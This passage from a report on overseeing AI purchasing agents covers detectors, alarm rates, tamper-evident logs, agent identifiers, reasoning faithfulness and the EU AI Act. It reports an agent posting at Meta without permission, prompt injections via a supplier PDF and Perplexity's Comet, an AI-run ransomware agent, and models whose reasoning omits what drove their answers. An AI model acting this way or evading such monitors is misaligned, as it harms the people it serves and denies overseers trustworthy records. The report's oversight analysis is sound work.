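Keeping all of this costs money. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agents sign up new clients, where storing and processing every reasoning step and tool call would become impractical. They recommend recording more about high-stakes work and less about the rest. For the pump manufacturer, a good policy would be to keep everything the agent read before placing an order and delete the lookups that didn't lead to one. Keeping full details of orders but only a brief note of stock lookups would be worse, because the seal mistake began with a stock lookup and the note could leave out the details needed to trace it.

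### Detectors

The simplest detector is a threshold. For example, the software might alert a buyer to any order for more than 450 seals, or any price more than 10% above the contracted one. This resembles a guardrail, except that the order goes ahead while the buyer looks into it. Thresholds cost almost nothing to run, and the buyer can see at once what triggered the alert. But somebody has to choose a sensible figure for every part the plant buys.

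A baseline detector works out the figures from past orders. If the plant's orders for seals average *μ* = 150 with a standard deviation of *σ* = 40, the software scores a new order of *x* seals as

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ* = (540 − 150) / 40 = 9.75.

A common setting raises an alarm at a score of 3, so this order would stand out clearly. It would have scored just as high if the stock record had been right and the plant had really needed 540 seals. The detector finds unusual orders, and a person has to work out which of them are mistakes. The detector can also learn the wrong baseline. If the agent has bought too many gaskets since its first day, the detector will treat those orders as normal.

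Trained classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled as acceptable or not. The best-known cost figures come from Anthropic, whose classifiers screen a model's output for content that breaks its policies. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, the classifiers once added 23% to the cost of running the model and now add about 1%. Anthropic cut the cost by running a light check on everything and the expensive analysis only on the small share that looks risky. If the expensive analysis still costs as much per case as it used to, it can run on at most about one case in 23. Anything the light check passes by mistake doesn't go on to the expensive analysis.

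Those classifiers look for dangerous content, not bad purchases. A company that wants one for purchasing needs many labelled examples of bad orders, and most have few. Classifiers can perform poorly even when examples are plentiful. Shi and colleagues compared Progent with detectors built only to find planted instructions, and the detectors did badly at that task.

A second language model can act as a judge that reads the trace and the proposed action, then decides whether the action makes sense for the task. It could notice that an email to one supplier quotes another supplier's price, which would be hard to express as a threshold. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, the 2026 International AI Safety Report recommends that monitors also read the agent's chain of thought, the text it writes while working out what to do, so that they can catch an unsafe plan before the agent acts on it.

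The judge has some of the agent's weaknesses. If it reads the supplier's PDF, the hidden sentence might mislead it too, and if it reads the stock record, it will also see 60 seals. It is better to give the judge information that the agent didn't use, such as last year's orders or the latest warehouse count. A judge as large as the agent's own model, reading the same text before every action, could also nearly double the cost of the model calls. Google DeepMind, which has far more money for monitoring than a pump manufacturer, published a plan in June 2026 for monitoring its own internal agents and expects oversight to require "increasingly costly measures".

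### Predicting a violation

These detectors all assess an action the agent has taken or is about to take. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) is designed to warn earlier, by estimating how likely the agent's current situation is to end in harm.

An expert defines the unsafe outcome and chooses a few yes-or-no conditions relevant to it. Each combination of answers is a "state". The software then counts how often the agent moved from each state to each of the others in traces of earlier work, which gives a probability for every move. It adds one to the count of each possible move so that unobserved moves don't get a probability of zero. While the agent works, the monitor identifies the agent's current state and calculates the probability that it will never reach the unsafe outcome. If that probability falls below a threshold *θ*, the monitor intervenes.

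Suppose, for example, that a supplier has sent new bank details. The unsafe outcome is that the company pays into the new account before anybody has phoned the supplier to confirm it. In past traces, someone confirmed the details immediately in 80% of cases, and in the other 20% an agent approved an invoice first. Once that had happened, half of the payments went out before anyone made the call. Leaving out the small correction for unobserved moves, the probabilities of staying safe are:

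*P*(safe | new details) = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9

*P*(safe | new details, invoice approved) = 0.5

With *θ* = 0.7, the monitor does nothing when the details arrive. It raises an alarm when the agent approves the invoice, while the money is still in the company's account.

Someone still had to name the unsafe outcome, so the method gives earlier warning only of harms the company already fears. It would have missed the surplus seals unless an expert had listed over-buying as unsafe. It therefore only partly supports the argument that monitoring can catch what nobody predicted.

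Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested the method in driving and household simulators. In seven driving scenarios that ended in a collision or a broken traffic law, the monitor gave some warning every time. They also ran it on safe drives to count false alarms.

| Threshold *θ* | Average warning, shortest to longest scenario | False alarms on safe drives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 to 15.84 seconds | 0% |
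| 0.5 | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds | 100% |

The monitor gave the 38.66-second warning at a setting that also raised an alarm on every safe drive. At the setting with no false alarms, the warning in one scenario was a hundredth of a second, too short for any person to use.

The monitor was fast enough, taking about 100 milliseconds per check in the driving tests and under 50 in the household ones, where it calculated the probabilities in advance. Getting enough data is a bigger problem. The researchers learned each model from 30 traces. To be 95% confident that a probability was within ten percentage points of the truth, they would have needed between 185 and 1,016 traces for driving, and between 530 and about 100,000 for household work. A company that changes suppliers' bank details twenty times a year would take many years to collect that many.

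The calculation also assumes that what happens next depends only on the current state, not on how the agent got there. But a purchasing agent's history often matters. For example, the monitor can distinguish a supplier who changed bank details once in ten years from one who has changed them three times since March only if somebody made the frequency of changes one of the conditions.

### How early the response must come

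An alarm helps only if somebody can act on it before the harm becomes permanent. In symbols, the company needs

*t*(detect) + *t*(review) + *t*(act) < *t*(too late).

Suppose the software flags an order after five minutes, a buyer reads the alert 45 minutes later, and the buyer then takes ten minutes to stop the order. The total is an hour, which may or may not be fast enough, depending on what the agent did.

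| Action | How long the company can undo it | Response that can work |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting an order in the ERP system | Until someone sends it | Alert a buyer, who deletes the draft |
| Sending an order to a supplier | Often until production starts, perhaps for a fee | Alert a buyer within the hour, who cancels |
| Emailing a confidential price | Not at all once the other side has read it | Check the email before it leaves |
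| Releasing a payment | Perhaps minutes, and only if the bank can recall it | Hold the payment beforehand |

Even the most committed supporters of monitoring therefore have to accept something like a guardrail for payments. A monitor can work correctly and still report a $90,000 theft an hour after the transfer, when the money is already gone. An attack can also move faster than the people watching for it. In a ransomware campaign that Sysdig's researchers call JADEPUFFER, an AI agent diagnosed and repaired its own failed login in 31 seconds.

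Sysdig's monitoring product can allow an action, hold it for approval or block it, and it can kill the agent's process if a forbidden action gets through. Customers start in an alert-only mode and switch to enforcement when they are ready.

Instead of stopping the agent, a monitor can warn it and let it reconsider. ProbGuard's household tests compared the two approaches using gpt-4o-mini, an older model. Without a monitor, 40.63% of tasks ended unsafely and the agent completed 59.38%. With *θ* = 0.9, stopping the agent at every predicted violation cut the share of tasks that ended unsafely to 2.60%, but the agent completed only 10.42%. When the monitor instead added a warning to the model's instructions, 14.07% of tasks ended unsafely and the agent completed 47.74%.

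A warning is therefore a reasonable first response to a draft order, where one bad result in seven is tolerable because a buyer can delete the draft. A warning would protect payments poorly, especially against a planted instruction that has already misled the model.

Withdrawing the agent's credentials is more drastic. If the company disables the purchasing agent's ERP account, the agent can't create more orders, whatever the model outputs. The orders it has already sent stay valid, and suppliers go on filling them until somebody cancels them. Shutting the agent down completely can leave work half finished, for example with castings on order and no lorry booked to collect them.

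Someone then has to reverse what can be reversed. The trace provides a list of orders to cancel, goods to return and suppliers to phone. The company should decide beforehand who makes those calls and who pays the restocking fees, because stopping an agent quickly is of little use without that plan.

The Basware executive suggests that companies respond to slower problems, such as falling accuracy, by reducing the agent's authority. For example, the agent could recommend actions it used to take alone. He says almost every deployment plan he sees explains how an agent's authority will grow, but very few explain how it will shrink.

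### A thousand alarms a day

Suppose a large retailer's agents take 50,000 actions a day, and 50 of them are harmful. The company buys a good detector, which catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags only 2% of the others. Each day it produces

0.95 × 50 ≈ 47 true alarms and 0.02 × 49,950 = 999 false ones.

Harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so even if a detector seems about 95% accurate, more than 95% of its alarms are false.

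In general, if *h* is the share of actions that are harmful, *d* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the share of harmless actions that it wrongly flags, then

share of alarms that are real = *dh* / (*dh* + *f*(1 − *h*)).

Improving *d* hardly helps. A detector that caught every harmful action would raise the share from 4.5% to 4.8%. Nearly everything depends on *f*.

If each alarm takes five minutes to check, 1,046 alarms take 87 hours. The retailer would need eleven people checking alarms all day, and about 21 of every 22 alarms would be false. At 30 seconds each, one person could check nearly all of them in a day, but 30 seconds isn't long enough to open a trace, find the stock record and phone the warehouse.

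Security departments already have this problem. Srikumar and Nguyen write that analysts there face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical ones, and that 71% report burnout. The burnout figure gives a fair idea of what the retailer's eleven reviewers could expect, though it doesn't measure how many attacks the analysts miss.

Requests for approval cause similar trouble. A manager who receives a held order knows that the plant is waiting for the parts. The Basware executive says that when people receive a few hundred recommendations before lunch, with no explanation of why they need attention, they stop reviewing and start clicking. He is describing his own customers' offices rather than an experiment, and his company sells a product that promises to do better. But his account is plausible, because three hundred requests in a four-hour morning leave 48 seconds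 for each.

A manager with plenty of time can still go wrong, because people tend to accept a computer's suggestions without checking them carefully enough. Psychologists call this automation bias. It is a particular danger with language models, which give fluent explanations whether or not they are right. If the agent attaches the note "stock is 60, six-week need is 600, order 540", the arithmetic is correct, and the manager has no obvious reason to ask what the 60 refers to.

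### Meta and Amazon, March 2026

Two well-known incidents involved this kind of trust. At Meta, an employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and an engineer used an AI agent to analyse it. The agent posted an answer there without the engineer's permission. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that a second employee followed the agent's advice, and that for nearly two hours staff could reach sensitive company and user data they had no right to see. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* puts the exposure at over two hours. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and said it had no evidence that anyone had misused the data.

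Headlines called the agent rogue, starting with Mann's original report, *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*. A Meta spokesperson gave a milder account, saying that "the agent took no action aside from providing a response". Gadget Review's *Meta’s AI Agent Triggers Security Breach in Hours-Long Incident*, which reports the statement, adds that the engineer knew the answer came from a bot. But posting without permission is an action, and a rule that held the post for the engineer's approval would have stopped it.

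The case also shows that monitoring the agent alone is not enough. A monitor that followed only the agent would have recorded a single forum post. The damage came from a person's change to the access settings, and a monitor would have had to track who could open the data to detect it. Similarly, a buyer might place a bad order by hand on an agent's recommendation. The agent's trace would not contain the order, so only the order records could reveal the problem.

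Amazon's retail website suffered several serious outages in one week of the same month. The worst lasted six hours and stopped millions of customers from checking out, opening their accounts or seeing prices. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that internal documents referred to a "trend of incidents" connected with changes staff had made with AI assistance. Amazon disputed this, saying that only one incident directly involved AI tools and that the cause was an engineer acting on bad advice an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, not faulty AI-written code.

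Even if Amazon is right, its account should worry anyone who relies on human review. The agent read an outdated page, much as the purchasing agent read a stock record with the wrong unit, and the engineer who could have caught the mistake passed it on. Amazon responded by requiring extra review by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes. This will help if they check the source and its date. If they read only the agent's explanation, they can be misled in the same way as the first engineer.

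Neither incident involved purchasing. Srikumar and Nguyen list several other failures of agents in business, including a planted instruction that sent Perplexity's Comet agent to a user's banking site to extract login details. Neither they nor Wharton mentions a bad order or a misdirected supplier payment. This is weak evidence that purchasing agents are safe, because a company that buys 540 too many seals has good reason to keep quiet and use them up slowly, whereas a six-hour website outage makes the news.

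### Fewer alarms and better holds

Supporters of monitoring have several answers to the alarm calculations. The figures below again assume 50,000 actions and five minutes for each alarm.

| Change | True alarms | False alarms | Share real | Daily review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 999 | 5% | 87 hours |
| Wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless actions instead of 2% | 47 | 50 | 49% | 8 hours |
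| Put every alarm through a second, slower check | 43 | 50 | 46% | 8 hours |
| Watch only the actions with serious consequences | 38 | 39 | 49% | 6 hours |

Reducing false alarms twentyfold would be the best solution, but that takes a better detector, which a company may not be able to get. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms, but it usually also means catching fewer harmful actions. In ProbGuard's driving tests, the setting with no false alarms gave the least advance warning.

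The second check in the table confirms 90% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones. Anthropic used the same approach, with a test that takes little compute for everything and one that takes more for what remains. With the second check, the retailer would miss seven harmful actions a day instead of two or three, but would need about ten fewer reviewers. The calculation assumes that the two checks make different mistakes. A second language model that reads the same misleading documents as the first may make the same ones too often.

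Srikumar and Nguyen's strongest recommendation is to rank actions by their consequences. They complain that companies now decide what to monitor by what they can afford, and compare this to a hospital choosing which patients to monitor by the price of the sensors. The last row of the table shows a hypothetical case in which 2,000 of the retailer's actions commit money or change a supplier's record, and these include 40 of the 50 harmful ones. One person could then review the alarms in a day, but nobody would look at the remaining 48,000 actions, which include the other ten harmful ones. One of those ten might be the email with the rival's confidential price, so "serious consequences" has to include more than spending.

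Sampling the rest takes fewer resources than checking all of it and still provides some oversight. Srikumar and Nguyen offer as a model the long-standing practice among network engineers of recording perhaps one packet of data in every 1,000. Sampling works well for common faults but is almost useless for rare ones. If the agent were misreading units on one order in twenty, a buyer who checked 100 random orders would find about five of the errors. But if the retailer checked one action in 1,000, it would find one of its 50 daily harmful actions only about once every 20 days.

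The remaining alarms and holds should be easier to judge. The Basware executive asks that reviewers be given the reason the system escalated the case, enough time to look at it, and real freedom to refuse. For the seals, a useful message would show the manager that the order is 3.6 times the usual size, that the stock record gives no unit, and that the warehouse can count the shelf in ten minutes. A message containing only "Approve order for $21,600?" would give the manager little basis for a decision.

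A company can test whether its reviewers are paying attention by adding a few orders it knows to be wrong to the queue each week, without sending them to the supplier, and counting how many the reviewers approve. If they approve most of them, the human check isn't working, and the company should lower the agent's limits until the queue is short enough for people to read.

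## The case for records that others can check

When a company tests its own reviewers, tightens its own rules and investigates its own agent's mistakes, a supplier waiting for payment or an auditor checking the accounts can't tell how well it did so. If the pump manufacturer says that a person approves every order above $25,000, and the only evidence comes from the team that runs the agent, outsiders have to take that team's word. Supporters of checkable records argue that no control deserves much trust if outsiders can't check it. A court can't enforce a limit if nobody can prove that the agent exceeded it, and the company can't repair a rule without knowing which one failed.

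*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) assesses three ways of giving outsiders information about AI agents. An agent identifier tells the other party that it is dealing with an agent, and possibly which one. Real-time monitoring lets the company running the agent, or a company whose tools it uses, flag problems as they happen. Activity logs keep some of the agent's inputs and outputs so that investigators can later connect an action with the people responsible for it. The paper presents these as options that need more study rather than rules to adopt immediately, partly because each can expose private information.

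Regulators and developers now often call the broader aim auditability. An agent is auditable if authorised people can reconstruct and verify its decisions and actions, while it works and afterwards. A log file makes this possible only if they can obtain it, it covers the whole chain of decisions, and they have some assurance that nobody has altered it.

### Four questions about one order

An investigator may want to know what the agent did, what information it used, who authorised it and why it chose that action. Evidence that establishes one of these is often not enough to establish the others.

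In the case of the 540 surplus seals, the ERP system's list of orders establishes what the agent did, and the supplier has its own copy of the order. Neither document shows who authorised the agent to buy seals, or that it read "60" from a stock record with no unit. The company can establish what the agent read only if it kept the text that the model received. The agent's reason is the hardest to establish, because the most obvious evidence is the model's own explanation, which may have little to do with what produced the order.

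### Agent identifiers

Suppliers need to be able to trace an order to the agent that placed it. According to Chan and colleagues, the designer of an identifier must decide which outputs carry it, who can see it, and whether it points to a particular agent or only shows that some agent took part. The pump manufacturer could attach one to every purchase order and every request to change a supplier's record, but leave it off stock lookups, which affect nobody outside the company. The supplier would then see the name "parts-buyer", the manufacturer's name and a person to contact.

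An identifier can also link to what Chan and colleagues call an agent card, which might list the underlying model, the agent's tools and permissions, previous incidents, and the companies that built and run it. A supplier that receives a strange order for castings could check whether the agent has permission to buy them. Suppliers could also refuse orders from agents without identifiers, which would give buyers a reason to adopt identifiers.

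A name in a message proves little, because a fraudster can also type "parts-buyer". A digital signature is better evidence. The manufacturer signs the order with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed it and that it hasn't changed since. Somebody still has to confirm which company the key belongs to, and Chan and colleagues suggest independent certifiers, like those that confirm the identity of websites.

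They also warn that if suppliers accept only agents from a few certified companies, buyers will have to use those companies' products even when others would suit them better. Identifiers won't reveal every agent, because an agent can leave its identifier off when it fills in a supplier's web form as a person would.

### The record of a held order

Suppose a new production plan calls for 835 seals, the stock record shows 60, and the agent asks for 775 at $40 each. The total is $31,000, so the checker holds the order for the purchasing manager, who approves it. An adequate record could look like this.

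| Field | Entry | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Buy enough seals for the new production plan | Planning system |
| Agent | parts-buyer, with the version of its harness | Harness |
| Authority | The purchasing director lets the agent buy from approved suppliers until 31 December; orders above $25,000 need approval | Access-control system |
| Policy version | Purchasing rules, version 7 | Checker |
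| Model requested | The provider's general name for the model | Harness |
| Model reported | The exact version that answered | Model provider |
| Data sources | Stock record, read at 9:12: "60", no unit; production plan: 835; contract price: $40 | ERP system |
| Proposed action | Order 775 seals from the contract supplier for $31,000 | Harness |
| Decision | Hold, because the total is above $25,000 | Checker |
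| Approver | The purchasing manager, signed in, approved these exact details at 10:40 | Approval system |
| Outcome | Order sent at 10:41; 775 seals received; invoice paid | ERP system and warehouse |

The right-hand column is there because whether anyone can trust a record depends on who wrote it and who could change it, as Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. If the agent wrote that the manager had approved the order, the entry would be weak evidence. A record from an approval system that the agent can't write to would be much stronger.

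The approval must also cover the details of the order. Zhao describes an invented firm that requires a person to approve every external email with an attachment. The agent's chat window logs a user's confirmation, and the agent emails a document to a press address. But the server that issues permissions holds no permission for that recipient and document, so the email broke the policy despite the user's confirmation. Similarly, if the manager's approval didn't name the supplier, quantity and total, the agent could get approval for 775 seals and then order 1,775, and the log would still contain an approval.

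The record needs the policy version because the policy can change. If the company raises the limit to $40,000 in January, an auditor reading the record in March would need the version to understand why the checker held an earlier order for $31,000.

Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, describes software for auditing agents that records both the model requested and the model reported, in case the provider has switched versions. The software also saves the complete text the harness assembles before each model call, the tool descriptions, and any stored notes about the user.

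Stored notes about a user's preferences can strongly affect a model's output. Hagar tested six models in 3,000 runs, asking about the 2026 US midterm elections and fixing the search results in advance. A note that the user preferred a certain publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three sources cited. A note that a buyer likes dealing with a particular supplier might influence a purchasing agent in the same way, and a record listing only the stock level and the contract price would not show that influence.

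*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes also recording when the agent started, paused and stopped, and any human corrections. The paper illustrates the framework with an email agent but does not test it. Still, start and stop times would help an investigator who finds an order placed while the agent was supposed to be off.

### What chained hashes can prove

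Six months later, the warehouse holds 540 surplus seals. The purchasing manager approved the order without noticing that the stock figure had no unit. Someone with access to the log could make that approval look more reasonable by changing "60, no unit" to "60 seals".

Hashes can expose this kind of edit. A hash is a short string calculated from a piece of data, and changing even one character of the data gives a completely different string. In the system that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, the hash of each log entry also depends on the entry before it:

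*h*ₙ = SHA-256(*h*ₙ₋₁, *n*, *r*ₙ)

Here *n* is the entry's number, *r*ₙ is its content, *h*ₙ₋₁ is the hash of the previous entry, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function.

Suppose the order for seals is entry 412. After the edit, its content no longer matches the stored hash, so anyone who recalculates the chain will find a break at 412. The editor can replace that hash, but the hash of entry 413 depends on the old value, so the break moves to 413. To hide the edit, the editor must recalculate every later hash. Deleting an entry from the middle of the log also breaks the chain.

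An administrator who controls the whole database could recalculate the chain in seconds. *aiAuthZ* therefore recommends copying the latest hash to a place where nobody can rewrite it. If the manufacturer sends that hash to its auditor every night, a chain rewritten in April won't match the hash the auditor received in October. An edit made before the nightly copy would still escape notice. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) observes that without an outside copy, outsiders still have to trust the operator.

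Even an unbroken chain doesn't show that an entry was true when the company wrote it. The stock record did contain "60", and the hash protects that misleading figure as well as it would a correct count.

The chain can't show that the log is complete either. If the agent places an order by a route that bypasses the logging software, the order gets no entry number and the numbering continues without a gap. To find such orders, the auditor needs a second record that the agent doesn't write. An order usually leads to an invoice and a payment, so the auditor can compare the log with invoices and bank statements, looking for purchases that have no log entry and log entries that match no purchase. An email that reveals a rival's price leaves no invoice, so for emails the company would need the mail server's own log.

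### Making a promise testable

An auditor could not check the claim "a person approves every large order" without knowing what counts as large, which months the claim covers and what evidence would settle the matter. Zhao calls a claim auditable only if the company specifies four things before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

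The pump manufacturer could instead claim that, under version 7 of its rules, the purchasing manager approved each of parts-buyer's March orders above $25,000 before it went out. The auditor would check this against the approval system's log and the ERP system's list of orders, and compare that list with invoices to make sure it was complete.

One large order without an approval contradicts the claim that a manager approved every large order, provided that the approval log is complete for the relevant period. Supporting the claim takes far more work, because the auditor has to account for every order and match each large one to an approval. If the approval system lost an afternoon's data and a large order went out that afternoon, the auditor may be unable to decide whether the claim is true, and should name the missing record. Even complete records won't show whether the manager understood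 what the approval was for.

### Logs written for developers

Published descriptions of agents rarely contain enough for an outsider to make such a check. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public documents about systems that act on a user's behalf. Forty-six were research papers, and the rest included technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. One coder recorded whether each document described certain functions clearly, described them only in part, or left them unclear or absent.

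| Function | Clear | Partial | Unclear or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools the agent acts through | 40 | 15 | 8 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| Limits of the agent's authority | 17 | 38 | 8 |
| A checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 16 |
| Checking by something independent of the agent | 4 | 36 | 22 |
| Undoing or repairing an action | 2 | 38 | 22 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 | 28 | 34 |

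Three rows add up to 62 because the coder judged that the function didn't apply to one document. The only clear account of how people could challenge an action came from general work on AI design, not from a description of an agent in operation.

Shi and DiFranzo attribute the pattern to why developers keep traces, which is to reproduce failures and score tasks. A trace may therefore show that an agent sent a message but not which request authorised the recipient or who can retract the message. A supplier disputing the $31,000 order needs an order number, the authority the buyer claimed, the name of the company responsible, and somebody who can correct the mistake, so a list of model calls is of little use to it.

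The figures don't show how many working agents lack these things. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with plenty of technical detail, no second coder checked the judgements, and companies may have controls that they don't publish. Research papers also have little reason to explain complaints procedures. The 17 other documents followed the same pattern, with nine clearly describing traces and none clearly describing repair, but that is a small sample. The study does support the narrower conclusion that someone relying on the public documentation would often struggle to find out how to dispute what an agent had done.

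Shi and DiFranzo also worry that companies will answer every complaint with more logging. Even with better logs, the injured party may still have to do all the work of proving the error, often after it is too late to undo. They suggest following a single action through permission, execution, trace, checkpoint, independent check, repair and challenge, to see where the connection breaks. The record of the $31,000 order would fail at repair and challenge. It should also include the supplier's terms for returning surplus seals, and a contact and deadline for disputes.

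### Does the model's reasoning explain the order?

In its chain of thought for the $31,000 order, the model might write that the plan needs 835 seals and 60 are in stock, so 775 are missing. The evidence is mixed on whether such text reveals what produced an action, so storing it as the reason for the order, though convenient, could be misleading.

Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models questions that contained hints to the answer, then examined the cases where a model used the hint. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) summarises the results as showing that the written reasoning typically disclosed the hint in fewer than 20% of those cases. Chen and colleagues concluded that reading a model's reasoning can reveal bad behaviour but can't rule it out.

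*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) offers evidence on the other side. It tested two small open models on a file-moving task, using pairs of histories that differed in whether a particular file was locked. When Qwen3-8B reasoned for itself, it moved the unlocked file in 45 of 114 pairs and never moved the locked one. When given the locked history with reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs. Qwen3.5-9B moved the unlocked file in 41 of 104 pairs with its own reasoning, and the locked file in 41 pairs with the swapped reasoning. In both models, the written reasoning appears to have determined the action even when it contradicted the history.

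Models sometimes act against their own correct statements. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) gives three examples in which a model reported that a direction was blocked and then chose it anyway. These illustrative cases can't show how common the behaviour is. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models trained to reason were substantially more faithful than ordinary models. It also cites work showing that a model can seem faithful while omitting a key factor, with large differences between model families.

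These findings are easier to reconcile if the model needs only some of its written steps. *One Faithful Pass* reports that reasoning affects the answer more when the problem takes more computation. A model may need to write out the steps of a long calculation to get the right answer, but it can respond to a hint without mentioning the hint. An agent's reasoning is therefore fairly good evidence of how it reached a complicated delivery schedule, but poor evidence that flattering text in a supplier's brochure did not influence its choice of supplier.

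An auditor can investigate that possibility more directly by repeating the task. With the agent's full inputs on record, the auditor could run the same request 100 times with the brochure and 100 times without it, then compare how often the agent chose the supplier. Hagar's experiment with stored notes worked this way. The comparison would show how the brochure affects the agent's choices in general, though it couldn't prove what happened in one particular run. The auditor would also need access to the same version of the model, which is another reason to record the version that answered.

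Many disputes don't depend on why the agent acted. A supplier seeking payment, for example, needs to show that the agent had authority to place the order, whatever the agent's reasons.

### Surveillance, secrets and storage

A record detailed enough for an investigator also reveals a lot about employees. A director could work out from the times in the log that the purchasing manager spends 40 seconds on each approval, and use the figure in a performance review. Shi and DiFranzo cite work by Chappidi and colleagues (2025) showing that keeping records for accountability can change how people work, increase surveillance and provoke resistance. Only nine of their 63 documents clearly addressed privacy or surveillance.

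The best answer is to give each person only the part of the record they need. Chan and colleagues distinguish how much detail someone can see from how many records they can see. The detail can be overall totals, records without names, or records that identify people. Access can cover every record, only the results of approved searches, or only specified records that someone has a compelling reason to inspect. For example, the director could see the department's average approval times, while an auditor investigating the $31,000 order could see who approved it. If the company tests its reviewers with deliberately wrong orders, it could report the results for the team as a whole.

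Shared records should also protect trade secrets. A supplier should see its own order and the agent's authority to place it, but not a rival's price that was in the agent's context. If the buyer and supplier disagree about the agent's limits, an independent auditor can inspect the full record and report only whether the order was within them.

The buyer could also give the supplier a hash of the relevant limits when it places the order, and reveal the limits only if there is a dispute. The supplier could then check that the buyer hadn't changed them since the order. The buyer should add a long random number to the limits before hashing them, because otherwise the supplier could try likely limits, such as $25,000 and $30,000, until one matched.

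*aiAuthZ* describes a way to delete sensitive text while keeping a log that nobody can alter. The software encrypts the text and stores it apart from the hashed fields of the log entry, which contain only a digest of that text. When the retention period ends, the software erases the text and records the erasure in the log. The chain still passes its check, so the company can prove that it held and approved the order without keeping every email behind it.

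How long to keep the full text depends on when problems are discovered. Chan and colleagues note that some harms appear only after an agent has stopped running. Shi and DiFranzo recommend setting different retention periods for different kinds of action and keeping selected records longer once a dispute begins. For seals, a sensible period might run until the warranty expires.

Storage is the weakest of the three objections, at least for purchasing. If each order has 200 kilobytes of text behind it, or roughly 30,000 words, a manufacturer placing 5,000 orders a year would need one gigabyte a year. At the same size per action, a retailer whose agents take 50,000 actions a day would need about 3.7 terabytes a year, which fits on a single disk drive. Agents that read images or repeatedly send the same long document to the model would need more, although the company can store each document once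 and refer to it by its hash. Protecting the records and paying people to examine them would probably cost much more than storing them.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some record-keeping compulsory, mainly for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires those systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. The Act as adopted in 2024 also requires companies that use a high-risk system to keep any logs they control for at least six months. As Zhao points out, Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. A company could therefore log a great deal and still be unable to prove that someone approved an order.

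An agent that reorders seals is probably not high-risk, because ordinary purchasing is not in Annex III, the Act's main list of high-risk uses. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the annex covers specified uses in areas including employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, but not every system in those areas. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also mentions biometrics, migration and access to essential services.

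Some supply-chain agents could count as high-risk under the employment category, which includes systems that allocate work based on people's behaviour or evaluate their performance, and extends to access to self-employment. An agent that assigns loads to self-employed lorry drivers based on their past conduct could qualify. So could a separate AI system that used the purchasing agent's logs to rate the buyers who approve its orders. The classification depends on what the company uses the system for, so two agents built on the same model can be subject to different requirements.

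The EU gave companies with high-risk systems more time when it adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into certain products already covered by EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028.

Despite the postponement, EU privacy law still applies to personal data that companies process under the AI Act, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. A European pump manufacturer must therefore already justify keeping a log of how its purchasing manager handles approvals. The AI Act may never require it to log the agent's orders, so a customer or supplier that wants those records will usually have to ask for them in its contract, which should specify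 the fields, the retention period and the people who may inspect them.

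## The case for proving reliability before granting authority

Suppose the pump manufacturer tests its purchasing agent by giving it the same stock record, production plan and price three times, and the agent asks for 200 seals, then 350, then 540. At $40 each, all three orders are below the $25,000 limit, so the checker would allow any of them. A monitor might flag the largest. The log would record whichever order was sent, and an auditor could confirm that nobody had altered the entry. But at least two of the three quantities are wrong, and none of these controls would show what the right quantity is.

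Some specialists therefore want companies to find out how reliably an agent does the work before letting it spend money. They argue that if an agent often makes poor decisions, people have to review its held orders, answer its alarms and send back the goods, which may leave the company with more work than before. They also argue that controls miss some poor decisions, such as when an agent wastes $3,000 on every order but stays under a $25,000 limit.

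Companies already wait for new employees to prove reliable before giving them more authority, for example by raising a junior buyer's approval limit after a year of sensible orders. A language model may explain inventory theory well and still have no such history. The Basware executive makes this point in TechRadar, saying that competence in a demo is not a track record in the process.

### Four agents play the Beer Game

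*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this view. It uses the Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, the first three players decide how many cases of beer to order from the next player up the chain, and the fourth decides how many to make.

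A case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and a case that a player owes but can't yet deliver costs $1. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the players can't talk to each other. An order takes a week to reach the next player, and the beer takes another two weeks to arrive. Players often forget about beer that is already on its way, so they order it again and later receive both lots. Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that, and this one small change is enough to cause chaos in most classrooms.

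The researchers replaced all four players with agents. Each agent received figures for its current stock, the number of cases it owed, the latest order from its customer, and its own last order and delivery. It had to reply with one number. Every model in the table played the same 25-week game 30 times, with the same customer demand each time.

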